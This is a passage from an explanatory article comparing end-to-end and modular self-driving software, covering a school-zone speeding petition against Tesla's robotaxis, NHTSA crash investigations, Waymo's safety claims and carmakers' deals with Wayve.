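A petition claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. Lambert reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was still deciding whether to investigate. If the claim is true, the network might be missing the signs, or it might have learned to speed from human drivers who do the same near schools. An explicit speed limit and a checker would help if the network had learned to speed, but they would help with missed signs only if the checker had its own way of detecting them.

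After a crash, it can be unclear whether Tesla's software was driving. In June 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving assistance system. His statement alone doesn't establish which system was on or what it did.

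One also cannot compare the designs by counting reports. The 58 reports came from a group of 2.88 million Teslas whose owners used FSD for an unknown share of their driving, whereas Waymo owns its fleet and knows how far each car has driven without a human. Tesla's drivers were also supposed to correct the software's mistakes, so every crash involved a failure of supervision.

### Waymo's safety bar and Wayve's customers

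Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety standard. His claim deserves some weight because Waymo runs the largest driverless service discussed here. But it also serves Waymo's interests as the market leader, as Axios noted, and Waymo hasn't published the standard as a number.

Thirumalai also argued for lidar, radar and detailed maps in that interview, so he was defending a whole approach to driving, not just explicit objects and lanes. The freeway recalls three months later show that a system can pass Waymo's own process and still have serious gaps. They don't refute his argument, because a pure model might have done worse in the same construction zones.

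Waymo's position is also closer to its rivals' than the interview suggests. In its August article, Waymo complained of "modular spaghetti" and argued for letting data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what matters. Elluswamy could have made the same argument for Tesla. Waymo does reject a single black box with no independent check.

The carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis have invested in Wayve, according to a funding announcement carried by Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles. Wayve's system relies on end-to-end learning. Mercedes-Benz also reached an agreement with Wayve in September 2026. Wayve planned robotaxi trials with Uber in 2026 and expects cars with its software to be on sale from 2027.

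Such deals are evidence that large manufacturers find the technology promising and the terms acceptable. Carmakers have a lot to lose from a dangerous product, and their engineers may have seen test results that outsiders haven't. But a carmaker might choose Wayve's software for its flexibility about sensors and maps even if it were no safer than a hybrid.

The first cars will also have to meet a lower standard than a robotaxi because they will offer "hands-off" driving, in which the car steers and responds to traffic while a person supervises. "Eyes-off" driving, which lets the person stop watching the road, is planned for later. A carmaker can reasonably approve a system for supervised driving without having decided that it can replace the driver.

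The deals aren't clear evidence that companies prefer a purely end-to-end design either. Wayve's system has its own safety subsystem, and Mercedes-Benz also uses NVIDIA's combination of end-to-end and classical software in the CLA.
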